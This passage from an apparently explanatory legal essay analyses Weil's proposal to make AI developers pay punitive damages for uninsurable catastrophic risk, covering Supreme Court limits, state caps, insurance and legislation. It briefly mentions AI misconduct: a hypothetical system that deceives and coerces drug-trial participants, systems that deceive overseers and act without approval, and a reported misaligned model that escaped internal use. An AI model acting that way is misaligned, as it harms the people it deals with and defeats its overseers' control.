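Very little of N falls on the participants. If the danger is spread evenly over the world's eight billion people, each person's share of the $2 billion is 25 cents. A participant with $100,000 of actual harm would have $100,000.25 of actual and potential harm combined, and the ratio would still be 200 to 1. The 25-cent estimate is crude, but that hardly matters, because Weil's premise is that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate, and the harm from a catastrophe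 that large necessarily falls mainly on people outside the lawsuit.

The case of the man with the gun now seems different from the participants' case. The owner of the glasses was standing in the crowd, and the bullet that broke them could easily have killed him. He can recover for that danger because he was the one exposed to it. The participants were in special danger from the drug, but they were in no more danger than anyone else from a later attempt by the AI system to do something far worse.

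A plaintiff should not be able to justify a large punitive award by ignoring how unlikely the catastrophe was. The argument for doing so would rely on *TXO*, where the justices asked what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had succeeded and did not multiply that by the chance of success. A catastrophe might have killed any of the participants, so if a life is worth $10 million, each of them faced $10 million of potential harm, and a $20 million award is only about twice that. But TXO was trying to take Alliance's money, so a court could sensibly ask what would have happened if it had succeeded. Nobody at the AI company was trying to kill the participants, and the same reasoning would make almost any driver who ran a red light owe damages for a death. Alabama's courts asked what harm was *likely* to result from the conduct. A catastrophe with a 0.2 per cent chance of happening is not likely,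 and the death of any one participant in it is even less so.

Weil told Filan that in almost every state, neither kind of lawsuit available after a death pays for what life was worth to the person who died. The estate can sue for the person's losses before death, and relatives can sue for their own losses from it. If a court applied those rules literally to a quick and painless extinction, damages would be zero, because nobody would suffer beforehand and no relatives would survive. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would do this, but he would like legislatures to change the rule. Without that change, a company could argue that even the $10 million figure overstates the harm that a court would recognise.

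Potential harm from the drug is easier to count. If the coercion exposed each participant to a one-in-ten chance of death, a court could add $1 million using the same value of life. Punitive damages of nine times the new total of $1.1 million would be $9.9 million. The company would notice an award that large. But the award would be based on the danger of the drug, so a developer whose system put a few people in serious danger would owe more than one whose system put the whole world in slight danger.

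### Is a risk the same as an injury?

Defenders of Weil's proposal can reply that the majority in *Williams* was worried about injuries Philip Morris had actually inflicted on other smokers, who might each have a separate claim that the company might have a separate defence against. The people a catastrophe would have harmed have no claims because it did not happen, and they could not have collected if it had. The company can defend itself at trial by using its own experts to contest the probability of a catastrophe. The formula also divides N among the plaintiffs, so that later juries do not charge the company for the same risk again.

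This answers the majority's first objection better than its second. A jury that struggles to estimate how many smokers in Oregon fell ill will struggle much more to estimate how many people might have died in a disaster that has never happened. The formula is useful only once the jury has that estimate. The majority's sentence limiting potential harm to harm the plaintiff might have suffered also applies directly to risks. To allow punitive damages for risks to other people, a lower court would have to explain why the justices did not mean that sentence, and most would not try.

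*BMW* adds a geographical limit. A state must justify a punitive award by its interest in protecting its own people and economy, and may not use the award to change lawful conduct in other states. *State Farm* went further and held that, as a general rule, states may not punish unlawful acts committed outside their borders. Suppose one per cent of the expected harm would fall in the state where the participants sued. That state's share of N is $20 million, or $200,000 for each participant. The ratio falls to 2 to 1, which is unremarkable, and the company pays one per cent of the cost of the risk. The other 49 states have an interest in the rest, but there may be no plaintiffs in those states to sue over it.

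California could answer that a developer in San Francisco created the whole risk there, so punishing it would not be an attempt to govern conduct in Alabama. That argument is stronger than Gore's, since BMW sold most of the repainted cars in other states. It does not solve the problem of harm to strangers, which arises wherever they live. Congress could avoid the problem of state lines because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, it has power to set disclosure rules for the entire country. But the Fifth Amendment also requires the federal government to provide due process.

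### Risk to others as evidence of blame

*Williams* still allows evidence about the wider danger. Conduct that endangers many people is more reprehensible than conduct that endangers a few, so a jury may consider the danger under the first guidepost. The majority allowed a lawyer to argue that conduct which harmed nobody else "nonetheless posed a grave risk to the public". The participants could therefore tell the jury about the 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe.

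The jury may consider that danger when judging the defendant's conduct, but it may not add damages to punish the defendant for it. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written the opinion in *BMW*, dissented. "This nuance eludes me," he wrote. He argued that jurors who raise an award because the defendant hurt other people are punishing it for hurting them. His example was a murderer who kills his victim with a bomb and injures dozens of bystanders, and who plainly deserves a heavier sentence than one who hurts nobody else. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams: A Confusing Distinction*, a law-review article, calls the majority's distinction "arguably contradictory".

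The distinction is hard to apply to an ordinary jury's award, because the jury gives no reasons for its number. If jurors hear in general terms that the company gambled with public safety and pick $900,000 per participant, they have probably stayed within the rule. Weil's formula makes a violation easy to identify because N is one of its terms. If an expert puts N at $2 billion and the jury divides by 100 and awards the result, the record shows that the jury broke the rule. The explicit calculation makes the formula more disciplined than a jury's sense of outrage, but it also makes the award easier for an appeals court to strike down.

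The jury might not hear all of the expert's testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court requires the trial judge, if the defendant asks, to protect against a significant risk that the evidence will lead jurors to punish the company for harm to strangers. Testimony about expected deaths worldwide would give the company good reason to ask. The judge could let the jury hear it with a warning about what it may be used for, or exclude the figures and let the expert describe the danger in words.

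So the participants could use the wider danger to raise the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages towards the top of the single digits, but probably not beyond. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of facing such a case, it would expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages for imposing $2 billion of risk.

Williams's widow kept her award, which was 97 times the compensation. The Supreme Court sent the case back without ruling on the ratio, and the Oregon court again upheld the full $79.5 million, on a point of state procedure. In 2009 the justices dismissed Philip Morris's last appeal without deciding it. The case is weak precedent for such ratios.

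The doctrine could also change. Four justices dissented in *Williams*, and Thomas repeated his view that the Constitution does not limit the size of punitive damages. A majority that adopted his view would remove most of the obstacles in this section. Until then, state courts must follow *Williams*.

### Fair notice

The Court cares about ratios partly because, under *BMW*, a person must have fair notice of both the conduct a state will punish and how severe the penalty might be. An executive who read every state's disclosure statutes in 1990 would have found nothing to suggest that failing to disclose a car's repainting could lead to a $2 million penalty.

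This would be a particular problem for the first company to lose if judges adopted Weil's proposal. Courts ordinarily apply a new common-law rule to the case in front of them, so the company would owe punitive damages under a rule that did not exist when it deployed the system. *BMW* cites criminal cases in which the Court held such unexpected punishments unconstitutional. It adds that civil defendants are entitled to some warning, though not to every protection criminal defendants get. A court could avoid the problem by applying the rule only to future cases, but then the plaintiffs who had persuaded it to adopt the rule would not benefit from it.

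Weil told Filan that a statute might provide much of the notice developers need. If a legislature announced that developers would owe punitive damages for uninsurable risk, with or without malice, a developer that then deployed a system could not claim surprise. That seems right about the conduct but is less clear about the amount, because a statute can publish the formula but not the value of N. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent and another at 2 per cent, the company knows only that it may owe $200 million or $20 billion. On the other hand, most companies facing punitive damages today have no formula, and a developer usually knows more than anyone else about how dangerous its system is.

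A statute could also help with the guidepost on comparable penalties. At present the comparison makes a large punitive award harder to justify, because California's SB 53 caps a developer's fine at $1 million per violation. If a legislature set much larger fines for deploying a dangerous system, a large award would look less excessive.

A legislature cannot avoid the constitutional limits on punitive damages by giving companies notice in a statute. *BMW* treats jury verdicts and statutory fines alike as exercises of state power, and *Williams* does not distinguish between punitive damages that judges developed and those that legislators authorised. An explicit statute requiring juries to award punitive damages against companies for risks to people outside the lawsuit would clearly violate the Constitution.

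Legislators have more freedom if they create their own penalty. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas law that made a railway pay $75 each to two passengers it had overcharged by 66 cents each, more than a hundred times the overcharge. The Court held that a legislature may base such a penalty on the public wrong instead of the private loss, so long as the amount is not wildly out of proportion to the offence. *BMW* cites that decision with approval. A statute might therefore set penalties for deploying AI systems in specified ways and let injured people collect them. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would allow a penalty of $20 million. If the money went to the state, the company could also invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines.

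Oregon already takes part of every punitive award, including the one against Philip Morris. Stevens thought this made such awards even more like criminal fines, and counting harm to the public more natural. Who receives the money doesn't matter for Weil's purposes, as long as the company pays it.

### Does punishment require a guilty mind?

Weil also warned Filan's listeners that even if a state stopped requiring malice or recklessness, the US Supreme Court would have to agree that punishing a company without either is consistent with due process. He thought this possible, but unlikely to happen through the ordinary development of the case law.

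The Court has never had to decide this point, so it remains unsettled. TXO, State Farm and Philip Morris had all deceived people, the jury in *Exxon* had found recklessness, and even the jury in *Gore* had found gross, oppressive or malicious fraud. The Court has not reviewed a large punitive award against a company that was merely careless, or one that took every reasonable precaution.

Much of what the justices have written points against such an award. *State Farm* lists signs of reprehensible conduct, including physical harm, disregard for safety, repetition and deceit, and says that any punitive award is suspect if none is present. It also says that punitive damages are for defendants so blameworthy that compensation is not enough. The drug trial does involve physical harm, but the company would say that the deceit was the system's and not its own. A footnote in *BMW* quotes an earlier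 case that calls it a basic constitutional violation to punish somebody for doing "what the law plainly allows him to do". A company under strict liability is in roughly that position, because the law permits it to deploy the system carefully and requires it only to pay for the harm.

Yet the Court has allowed juries to punish companies that did nothing wrong themselves. In *Pacific Mutual v. Haslip* (1991), an Alabama insurance agent pocketed premiums that should have paid for health cover, leaving one of his customers with a hospital bill. The jury punished the insurer for its agent's fraud under the broad rule of vicarious liability. The justices upheld an award of more than four times the compensation, reasoning that it would encourage insurers to supervise their agents. Due process therefore allows punitive damages against a party that was not itself at fault, though it may still require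 that someone was, as the agent was in *Haslip*.

Criminal law sometimes does not even require proof of intent or knowledge. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for rats in a company warehouse, without proof that he had meant any harm or known that the problem persisted. But he was fined only $250, and courts tolerate offences of this kind partly because the penalties are light.

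The best argument for Weil relies on the test in *BMW*, which is whether an award is grossly excessive *in relation to* the state's interests in punishment and deterrence. If a company will account for the risk it creates only if it has to pay $2 billion, it is hard to see how an award of that size exceeds the interest in deterrence. The Court came close to discussing this in *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman* (2001), where it mentioned Polinsky and Shavell's theory and allowed that it might be attractive as policy, but observed that juries do not normally calibrate deterrence so finely. If a state told its juries to do so, courts would at least face directly the question of whether such an award is constitutional.

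A modest punitive award without fault has a reasonable chance of surviving if a statute authorizes it and it stays within a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages. To uphold a $2 billion award on the same no-fault basis, the Supreme Court would have to give up the link between punishment and blame, the focus on harm to the plaintiff and the single-digit ratio.

### Caps that legislatures have set

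In many states the company would not need to rely on the Constitution, because a statute would already limit the award. Florida's section 768.73 normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. Three times a participant's $100,000 is $300,000, so the $500,000 figure applies. If each participant can claim that amount separately, the company pays $50 million in all, or 2.5 per cent of N.

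The limit rises to four times compensation or $2 million if the company acted solely out of unreasonable greed and its policymakers actually knew that the conduct was dangerous and likely to injure people. That would bring the total to $200 million, a tenth of N. Florida removes the cap only if the defendant specifically intended to harm the plaintiff and did so. Florida therefore requires a more culpable state of mind for larger awards, which is the opposite of what Weil needs.

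Another part of the same section may be a bigger obstacle to his scheme. It generally bars punitive damages against a defendant who has already paid them for the same course of conduct, unless a judge finds the earlier award totally insufficient. If the participants sued one at a time in Florida, the first might collect a hundredth of N and the other 99 might collect nothing.

Oklahoma would limit each participant to $100,000 for reckless conduct, because its cap is the greater of that sum and the actual damages. If the defendant acted intentionally and with malice, the cap is the greatest of $500,000, twice the actual damages, and the defendant's profit from its conduct. Virginia allows up to $350,000 for the whole lawsuit, which is $3,500 each if 100 participants sue together.

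California and New York have no general cap on punitive damages, so the limits there would usually be the constitutional ones. This somewhat helps Weil's proposal, since several leading AI developers have their headquarters in San Francisco. Legislatures can repeal or amend their caps, and a statute adopting his proposal would have to create an exception to them, but it could not create an exception to *Williams*.

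### Can an insurer pay?

A company's liability policy may not cover punitive damages, even if its limits are high enough. California's public policy forbids insurers from paying them, and New York has a similar rule. Florida forbids coverage where the company itself was at fault but allows it where the company is only vicariously liable. Other states, including Tennessee and Georgia, let insurers pay.

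The classic explanation for the ban on insuring punitive damages comes from a 1962 federal appeals case about a drunk driver. Judge John Minor Wisdom reasoned that if the driver's insurer paid the punitive damages, the driver would escape punishment and other policyholders would pay through their premiums. This reasoning makes sense for a drunk driver but less sense for a company that owes the money because its product was risky, since an insurer that expects to pay will charge risky companies more.

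Weil's plan to require insurance depends on the law allowing insurers to pay punitive damages. An insurer that might have to pay a $2 billion punitive award in a near-miss case would have a reason to estimate the chance of catastrophe before agreeing to a premium. If the law forbids it to pay punitive damages, it has no reason to consider anything but ordinary injuries. The company would then meet the insurance requirement with a policy whose price ignores the risk of catastrophe.

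A legislature that required AI developers to carry insurance would therefore have to specify that the policies cover punitive damages for uninsurable risk. It could keep the ban on insuring punitive damages that punish malice.

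## Could judges change the rules without a legislature?

Judges made most of the rules that stand in the way of Weil's proposal, and they can replace a common-law rule when deciding a case. Suppose the developer in the drug trial took every cheap precaution, and the participants still ask a court for $20 million each. To award it, the court would have to make three changes. The smallest would be to treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that the participants could win without proving negligence. Courts already have a doctrine for deciding which activities qualify. The court would also have to allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness, which American courts have required for generations. The largest change would be to base the award on a risk to other people that never materialised. Weil knows of no precedent for that, and the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution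 would probably forbid it even if state judges approved.

### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the doctrine from section 20 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on physical and emotional harm. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the resulting physical harm. An activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Physical harm means injury to people or damage to property, so the section would cover the participants' illness but not their losses if an AI system emptied their bank accounts.

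Courts have adopted strict liability without waiting for a legislature. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), reproduced by Open Casebook, a family blamed a company's blasting for damage to their property. Maine's courts had long required proof of negligence in blasting cases. The family asked the state's highest court to drop that requirement, as most other states had, and the court adopted the strict liability rule in the Restatement (Second).

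Weil told Filan that strict liability for AI was a "relatively modest ask", because a court would only be recognising a new instance of an existing category. But he thought courts would probably not put any kind of software development in that category until somebody persuaded them that the danger was real.

Another difficulty, according to Ramakrishnan, is that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A gun maker, for example, is not strictly liable for a shooting, because the danger comes from misuse of the gun and not from its sale. A developer that licensed its system to a hospital could make the same argument about the drug trial. That argument would be weaker if the developer ran the trial itself, or if the system did the damage while the developer was using it internally. Ramakrishnan notes that a misaligned model in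 internal use at a frontier developer has already escaped and caused trouble outside.

The other difficulty is common usage. Ramakrishnan argues that as more companies learn to build models with dangerous capabilities, it will become harder to call the activity uncommon. A comment on section 20 makes the problem more immediate, because it treats supplying electricity as a common activity even where a single company does it, since the wires reach most people's homes. Similarly, only a few companies train frontier models, but very many people use them. A court could avoid this problem by defining the activity narrowly, for instance as deploying a system that can deceive its overseers and act without their approval. Courts in states that follow the Restatement (Second) have more discretion, because common usage is one of six factors they weigh.

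Shavell (2018) calls the common-usage requirement a serious policy mistake because it exempts common activities from strict liability, however dangerous they are. He surveyed other countries and found that only the United States limits strict liability in this way. So a court that dropped the requirement would have respectable support.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability itself because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they collect only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. A developer that had to pay for the theft would have reason to make the model a worse teacher. Shavell and Weil would answer with subsidies for the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same incentive to remove the particular ability that might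 get it sued, and that subsidizing each useful ability would take more expertise than a legislature is likely to have.

Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous *capabilities* answers much of this objection, since teaching people to code is not one. But a court would still have to decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code and one that finds them only in simple code. They differ in how much risk they pose, and he thinks negligence law already handles such differences better than strict liability does. The drug trial is an easier case than these because nobody benefits from a system's ability to deceive the people it recruits.

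### Which courts could drop the mental-state requirement?

Each participant would receive only $100,000 by winning under strict liability. To get more, they would need the court to drop the mental-state requirement for punitive damages. Weil argues that allowing punitive damages for uninsurable risk, even under strict liability, is "clearly within the common law powers of state courts". That is right where courts created the requirement, but many legislatures have since put their own into statute.

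| State | Where the rule comes from | What judges could do without new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Delaware, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Hawaii | Court decisions that require malice, recklessness or similar | Drop the requirement |
| California, Florida, Texas | A statute that requires malice, gross negligence or similar | Interpret the statute's words |
| Washington, Massachusetts, Louisiana | Court decisions that refuse punitive damages unless a statute allows them | Overrule those decisions and then choose a standard |
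| New Hampshire | A statute that refuses them unless another statute allows them | Almost nothing |
| Nebraska | The state constitution, as its courts read it | Reinterpret the constitution |

California matters most because several leading developers are there. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), its Supreme Court abolished the rule that a plaintiff who was partly at fault recovered nothing, although the Civil Code of 1872 appeared to contain it. The court reasoned that the code's drafters had not meant to stop the common law from developing. Section 3294, which governs punitive damages, also dates from 1872, but the legislature rewrote it in the 1980s to define malice and raise the standard of proof. A court could therefore hardly claim that legislators had left those rules open for judges to develop.

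Texas is stricter still, because its statute requires actual awareness of an extreme risk even for gross negligence, the lowest level of fault that qualifies. Since an 1891 decision, Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters, has allowed punitive damages only when a statute authorizes them. Its Supreme Court could in principle overrule that decision, but it would have to accept punitive damages in general before it could consider Weil's unusual version.

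That leaves states such as Maryland, where judges have changed the standard more than once. In the early 1970s Maryland's highest court began allowing punitive damages for some grossly negligent conduct. Twenty years later, in *Zenobia*, it overruled itself and required actual malice or, for defective products, actual knowledge. Arizona's Supreme Court tightened its own rule in 2022, in a case about a truck driver who lost control in the rain. In *Zenobia* and the Arizona case, the courts used the power Weil describes to make punitive damages harder to get.

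The best precedent for a major change in the other direction comes from product liability. In a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of California argued that manufacturers should be liable even without negligence. No other judge joined his opinion. In 1963 he wrote the unanimous opinion that made this the law in California, and most other states followed. So courts can overturn a basic rule of tort law and spread the change across the country. But Traynor's court took nineteen years to adopt his view, which is a very long time in AI development.

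Weil told Filan that it would be valuable if even one state adopted his rule. He may be right, because a developer that sells everywhere can be sued in many places. But a court does not necessarily apply its own state's law to punitive damages. It may apply the law of the place where the defendant made the decisions, which for many AI companies is San Francisco.

### Why federal courts would not go first

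A company sued in another state can often move the case to a federal court. Under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), a federal judge hearing such a case must apply the state's law, including its common law. If the state's highest court has not settled a point, the judge predicts how that court would rule. Federal judges are cautious about predicting that a state court will abandon an established rule, and appeals courts regularly tell plaintiffs who want new state law that they should have sued in a state court.

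This limits what a plaintiff can gain by choosing a favourable state. If the participants sue a San Francisco developer in Pennsylvania, the state's judges could change the punitive damages standard, but the developer can normally move the case to a federal court, which will not change it. If they sue in a California state court, the developer normally cannot move the case because it is being sued in its home state, but section 3294 binds the judge there.

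Suing in Delaware might avoid this problem. A company can be sued in the state where it is incorporated, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Judges also created Delaware's standard for punitive damages, so they could change it. But a Delaware court might decide that California law should govern conduct in California, and nothing in its past decisions suggests that it would award punitive damages for harm caused by bad luck.

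A federal court can also send an unsettled question to the state's highest court, a process called certification. The Hawaiʻi or Maryland judges could then rule on Weil's proposal in a case that began in federal court. But a federal judge normally certifies a question only if the answer is in doubt, and in most states nobody seriously doubts that punitive damages require more than negligence.

### Could the new rule apply only to AI?

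A judge who likes Weil's proposal may still worry that it would change punitive damages law outside AI. Weil thinks courts could extend strict liability to AI alone, because they apply the doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities to one activity at a time. He sees no similar way to confine a new punitive damages rule. The requirement of malice or recklessness applies across tort law, so a court that dropped it would also be dropping it for careless drivers, surgeons and dog owners.

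His claim about strict liability seems right, subject to the difficulties already described. His claim about punitive damages is too pessimistic, because courts have often made special rules for one kind of defendant. California's judges allow punitive damages against an insurer that refuses in bad faith to pay a claim, but not for breach of most other contracts. *Zenobia* set a special test for manufacturers of defective products, and *Kolstad* added a defence for employers in discrimination cases. In each instance the court justified its rule by the relationship or the statute involved.

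For AI, the reason for an exception would be that nobody could collect compensation for the worst harm. The same reason applies to a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses, but not to an AI system that recommends films. A careful court would therefore define the exception by uninsurable risk. Most drivers and surgeons would be unaffected, since an insurer could pay for almost anything they might do. But a court that accepted this reasoning would soon hear from plaintiffs with a different reason for thinking that compensation deters too little. The jogger could point out that three other people never traced the dog's owner, and the court would have to explain why it had accepted only one of the two arguments.

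Courts could limit the rule by applying it only to abnormally dangerous activities. Plaintiffs could then seek punitive damages without showing recklessness only after persuading a judge that section 20 applied, and the judge would decide that question before the jury heard anything about catastrophes. Section 20 liability also covers only harm that results from what makes the activity dangerous. It would therefore exclude customers whom an AI system billed incorrectly, because billing errors are not the danger that justified strict liability.

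The rule would also cover people who blast rock or keep tigers, but they would usually owe nothing extra under the formula. A blasting company with adequate insurance, for example, creates no uninsurable risk, so its N is zero. The common-usage requirement is a more serious problem. If a court found that advanced AI was in common usage, plaintiffs would lose both strict liability and any chance of punitive damages without proof of recklessness, and the rule might then exclude the technology Weil designed it for.

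Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), give another reason to doubt that courts would adopt special rules. They write that tort law has moved over centuries from many different rules towards nearly uniform ones. They think AI needs the opposite, with negligence, product liability, strict liability and statutes each governing different uses and harms, and whether tort law can manage that is, in their view, an open question. They are more optimistic about the opacity of AI systems, because most tort standards depend on how reasonable the conduct or design was, not on anyone's state of mind. That helps plaintiffs seeking compensation, but those seeking punitive damages must still prove a state of mind unless a court removes the requirement.

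### New Zealand tries it and changes its mind

New Zealand's highest court relaxed the mental-state requirement for a time. The country is unusual because a public scheme pays people who suffer accidental injuries and bars them from suing for compensation. They can still sue for exemplary damages, as New Zealanders call punitive damages, so these are often the only damages an injured person can seek.

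*A v Bottrill* (2002) concerned a pathologist, Bottrill, who had repeatedly misread a woman's cervical smears. She developed cancer. A judge rejected her claim for exemplary damages. A wider review of Bottrill's slides then suggested that he had missed abnormalities at a very high rate, and she asked for a new trial. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that he could not owe exemplary damages for negligence unless he had knowingly taken a risk with his patients. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court, disagreed by three votes to two. The majority thought that outrageous negligence would nearly always involve conscious risk-taking, but saw no reason to rule out exemplary damages in the rare case where it did not.

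The rule in *Bottrill* lasted eight years, until New Zealand's new Supreme Court, which had replaced the Privy Council, decided *Couch v Attorney-General (No 2)* in 2010. Susan Couch was badly injured when a man on parole robbed the Auckland club where she was working and killed three other people. She alleged that the probation service had been grossly careless in supervising him. Four of the five judges held that courts can award exemplary damages for negligence only if the defendant recognised the risk and took it anyway. They regarded the damages mainly as punishment, and thought it wrong to punish somebody for a danger he had not noticed. Chief Justice Sian Elias dissented and would have kept the earlier rule.

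This shows that a common-law court can award punitive damages without conscious risk-taking, but it gives Weil only modest support. Even under *Bottrill* the conduct had to be outrageous, so a developer that took ordinary care would not have owed punitive damages. The Restatement (Third)'s new wording, which Hawaii adopted in *Guieb*, similarly allows punitive damages for conduct that is "otherwise" outrageous. The judges in *Couch* also had a local concern, that plaintiffs would use exemplary damages to get around New Zealand's accident scheme.

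Their main argument is also weaker when the defendant is a company rather than a person. Penalising a pathologist for mistakes he doesn't notice may not change his behaviour. But a company decides years in advance how much to spend on looking for mistakes, and it will spend more if it expects to pay for the ones it misses.

England's judges restricted exemplary damages much earlier. In *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), a draughtsman at an airline lost his job after he left his union and its officials threatened a strike. The House of Lords used the case to confine these damages to the three categories that England still recognises. Lord Devlin, who wrote the leading speech on the point, wanted to go further but felt bound by precedent. One category covers wrongs calculated to make a profit. It is meant to teach wrongdoers that "tort does not pay", which somewhat resembles Weil's argument. A developer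 might well calculate that a risky release would earn more than any court could make it pay. But the category requires a defendant who knows that it is doing wrong or does not care whether it is, so a careful developer would fall outside it. In 1997 England's Law Commission, an official law-reform body, proposed abolishing the categories and allowing such damages for most torts. Even that proposal would have required a deliberate and outrageous disregard of the plaintiff's rights, and the government did not act on it.

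Canada's Supreme Court refused to follow the English categories. In *Whiten v. Pilot*, the fire-insurance case, it allowed punitive damages for any kind of wrong if the conduct was a marked departure from ordinary standards of decent behaviour. It also told courts to take compensation and any other penalties into account, and to award no more than was still needed to punish, deter and denounce. Weil could use that instruction, since it ties the size of an award to its purpose. But the court reserved the remedy for malicious, oppressive and high-handed conduct. The courts of all three countries changed the law of punitive damages, and none now awards them against a defendant who was merely careless.

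### Calling the damages something else

If the mental-state requirement exists because punitive damages are a punishment, a court might avoid it by ruling that they are not a punishment. Judge Guido Calabresi, another founder of the economic analysis of law, suggested this in *Ciraolo v. City of New York* (2000). New York City had a policy of strip-searching everybody it arrested for minor offences, although the federal appeals court there had ruled years before that such searches were unconstitutional. After a neighbour complained about Debra Ciraolo, police arrested her and searched her under the policy. A jury awarded her $19,645 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages.

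The appeals court struck down the $5 million because the Supreme Court had held that cities are immune from punitive damages in civil rights cases. Calabresi wrote the court's opinion and added a separate one of his own. He reasoned, much as Polinsky and Shavell had, that extra damages could make up for the many people searched illegally who would never sue. He proposed calling them "socially compensatory" and thought the reasons for the city's immunity might not apply to them, since taxpayers can fairly be asked to pay for the harm a police policy does even if they don't deserve punishment for it.

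Sharkey developed the idea into what she calls societal damages, which would compensate people who suffered from the same wrong but are not in the lawsuit. Her *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (2021) proposes paying the money into funds that a statute, a common-law court or a settlement might create. A court has already done something similar without a statute requiring it. In *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (2002), an insurer had mishandled a dying woman's cancer treatment, and the jury awarded $49 million in punitive damages. The Ohio Supreme Court reduced this to $30 million, gave her husband $10 million and, after legal fees, sent the rest to a cancer research fund named after her.

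An AI case could work the same way. The participants might keep part of the $2 billion, and the rest could go to safety research. Weil also suggests putting some of the money into an AI safety fund, but he lists this among the changes that need legislation. *Dardinger* suggests that a determined court could do this without legislation.

Relabelling works less well for the award itself. The city had already searched tens of thousands of people, including Ciraolo, and the untraced joggers had already been bitten, so extra damages in those cases pay for injuries that people have suffered. Nobody has suffered from a catastrophe that did not happen, so it is odd to call payment for it compensation. The payment is closer to a fee for taking a risk, which courts are not used to charging.

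Section 3294 of California's Civil Code applies to damages awarded "for the sake of example and by way of punishing the defendant". The participants could argue that a payment with neither purpose is outside the section and so doesn't require malice. But another section of the Code measures ordinary tort damages by the harm the defendant caused, and people can recover only for harm they suffered themselves. An award for risks to the rest of the world fits neither section. The Supreme Court is also unlikely to let a state avoid the constitutional limit in *Williams* merely by renaming the payment.

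Calabresi's opinion is now older than Traynor's was when California adopted it, but no state court seems to have accepted socially compensatory damages as a separate category.

### Why Weil expects legislation instead

Weil does not expect judges to adopt his rule. He told Filan that they had ignored Polinsky and Shavell, who were far more prestigious than he was, and that they mostly follow precedent unless they have a good reason to reconsider it. Many of them also think tort law exists to express disapproval of wrongdoing, so extra damages without wrongdoing seem misplaced. He would still like plaintiffs to make the argument, because a court might accept it and even a defeat would bring the issue to legislators' attention.

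Weil's other reason is timing. A court can announce a rule only when somebody brings a suitable case, after the company has deployed the system, whereas a legislature can act early enough to affect the company's decision. If AI capabilities advance very quickly, the danger might arrive before the first cases finish. A legislature can also require insurance, which no court can do, and can limit the new rule to AI without having to reconcile it with the law on dogs and cars. Weil has written that his case for liability "should not be mistaken for an argument for judge-made law".

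According to Weil, one obstacle to legislation is that many of the state legislators he had been talking to were afraid to oppose the technology lobby. He was replying to Filan, who wondered whether the proposal might be popular because it is bad for large companies.

They have hardly been idle, though. According to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. Several of the measures that Ramakrishnan collects concern liability:

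- California's AB 316, now law, stops a defendant from arguing that it is not liable because the AI system acted autonomously.
- California's SB 243, also law, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.
- A Michigan bill would let minors whom companion chatbots have harmed sue for damages, including punitive damages.
- A Florida bill proposed letting minors and their guardians sue the operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation.
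- The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules modelled on product liability.

Michigan courts do not award damages meant to punish under the common law, only "exemplary" damages that compensate for humiliation and similar harms. The Michigan bill would therefore create a remedy that the state's judges have declined to create. But like the other measures, it concerns injuries that have already happened to identifiable people, so none of them would make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe.

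Most proposals that go further have not been enacted. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that legislators declare it abnormally dangerous to create or operate AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Anyone who created or operated such AI would face strict liability, and a victim could collect full damages from any one of the responsible parties. Developers that could show their systems were safe and controllable would instead face ordinary fault-based liability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability.

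Congress could also make matters worse for Weil by overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, warned that the moratorium could replace the accountability then emerging with a vacuum. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot abolish state tort law by itself. In August 2026 Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported that federal AI legislation was still moving slowly, and described lawsuits as one of the main near-term ways to get redress.

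A federal safety law could displace tort claims even if Congress did not intend it to, because judges sometimes infer that Congress meant to replace state law or find that the two conflict. Weil told Filan that Congress could easily prevent this with a savings clause, a provision stating that the statute leaves tort claims alone, but such a clause may not be enough. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The federal car-safety statute had a savings clause, but the Supreme Court still blocked her claim because it conflicted with a regulation that let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. A savings clause for AI would have to state explicitly that a developer that follows federal rules can still owe damages.

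Federal safety regulation does not always rule out punitive damages. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and became contaminated. After her death in a car crash, her father sued the operator, Kerr-McGee, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 1984 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the award did not conflict with federal law, because Congress had expected state tort remedies to remain available. Four years later Congress barred punitive damages for nuclear accidents where the government had promised to cover the company's liability.

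## Could a court treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional or reckless?

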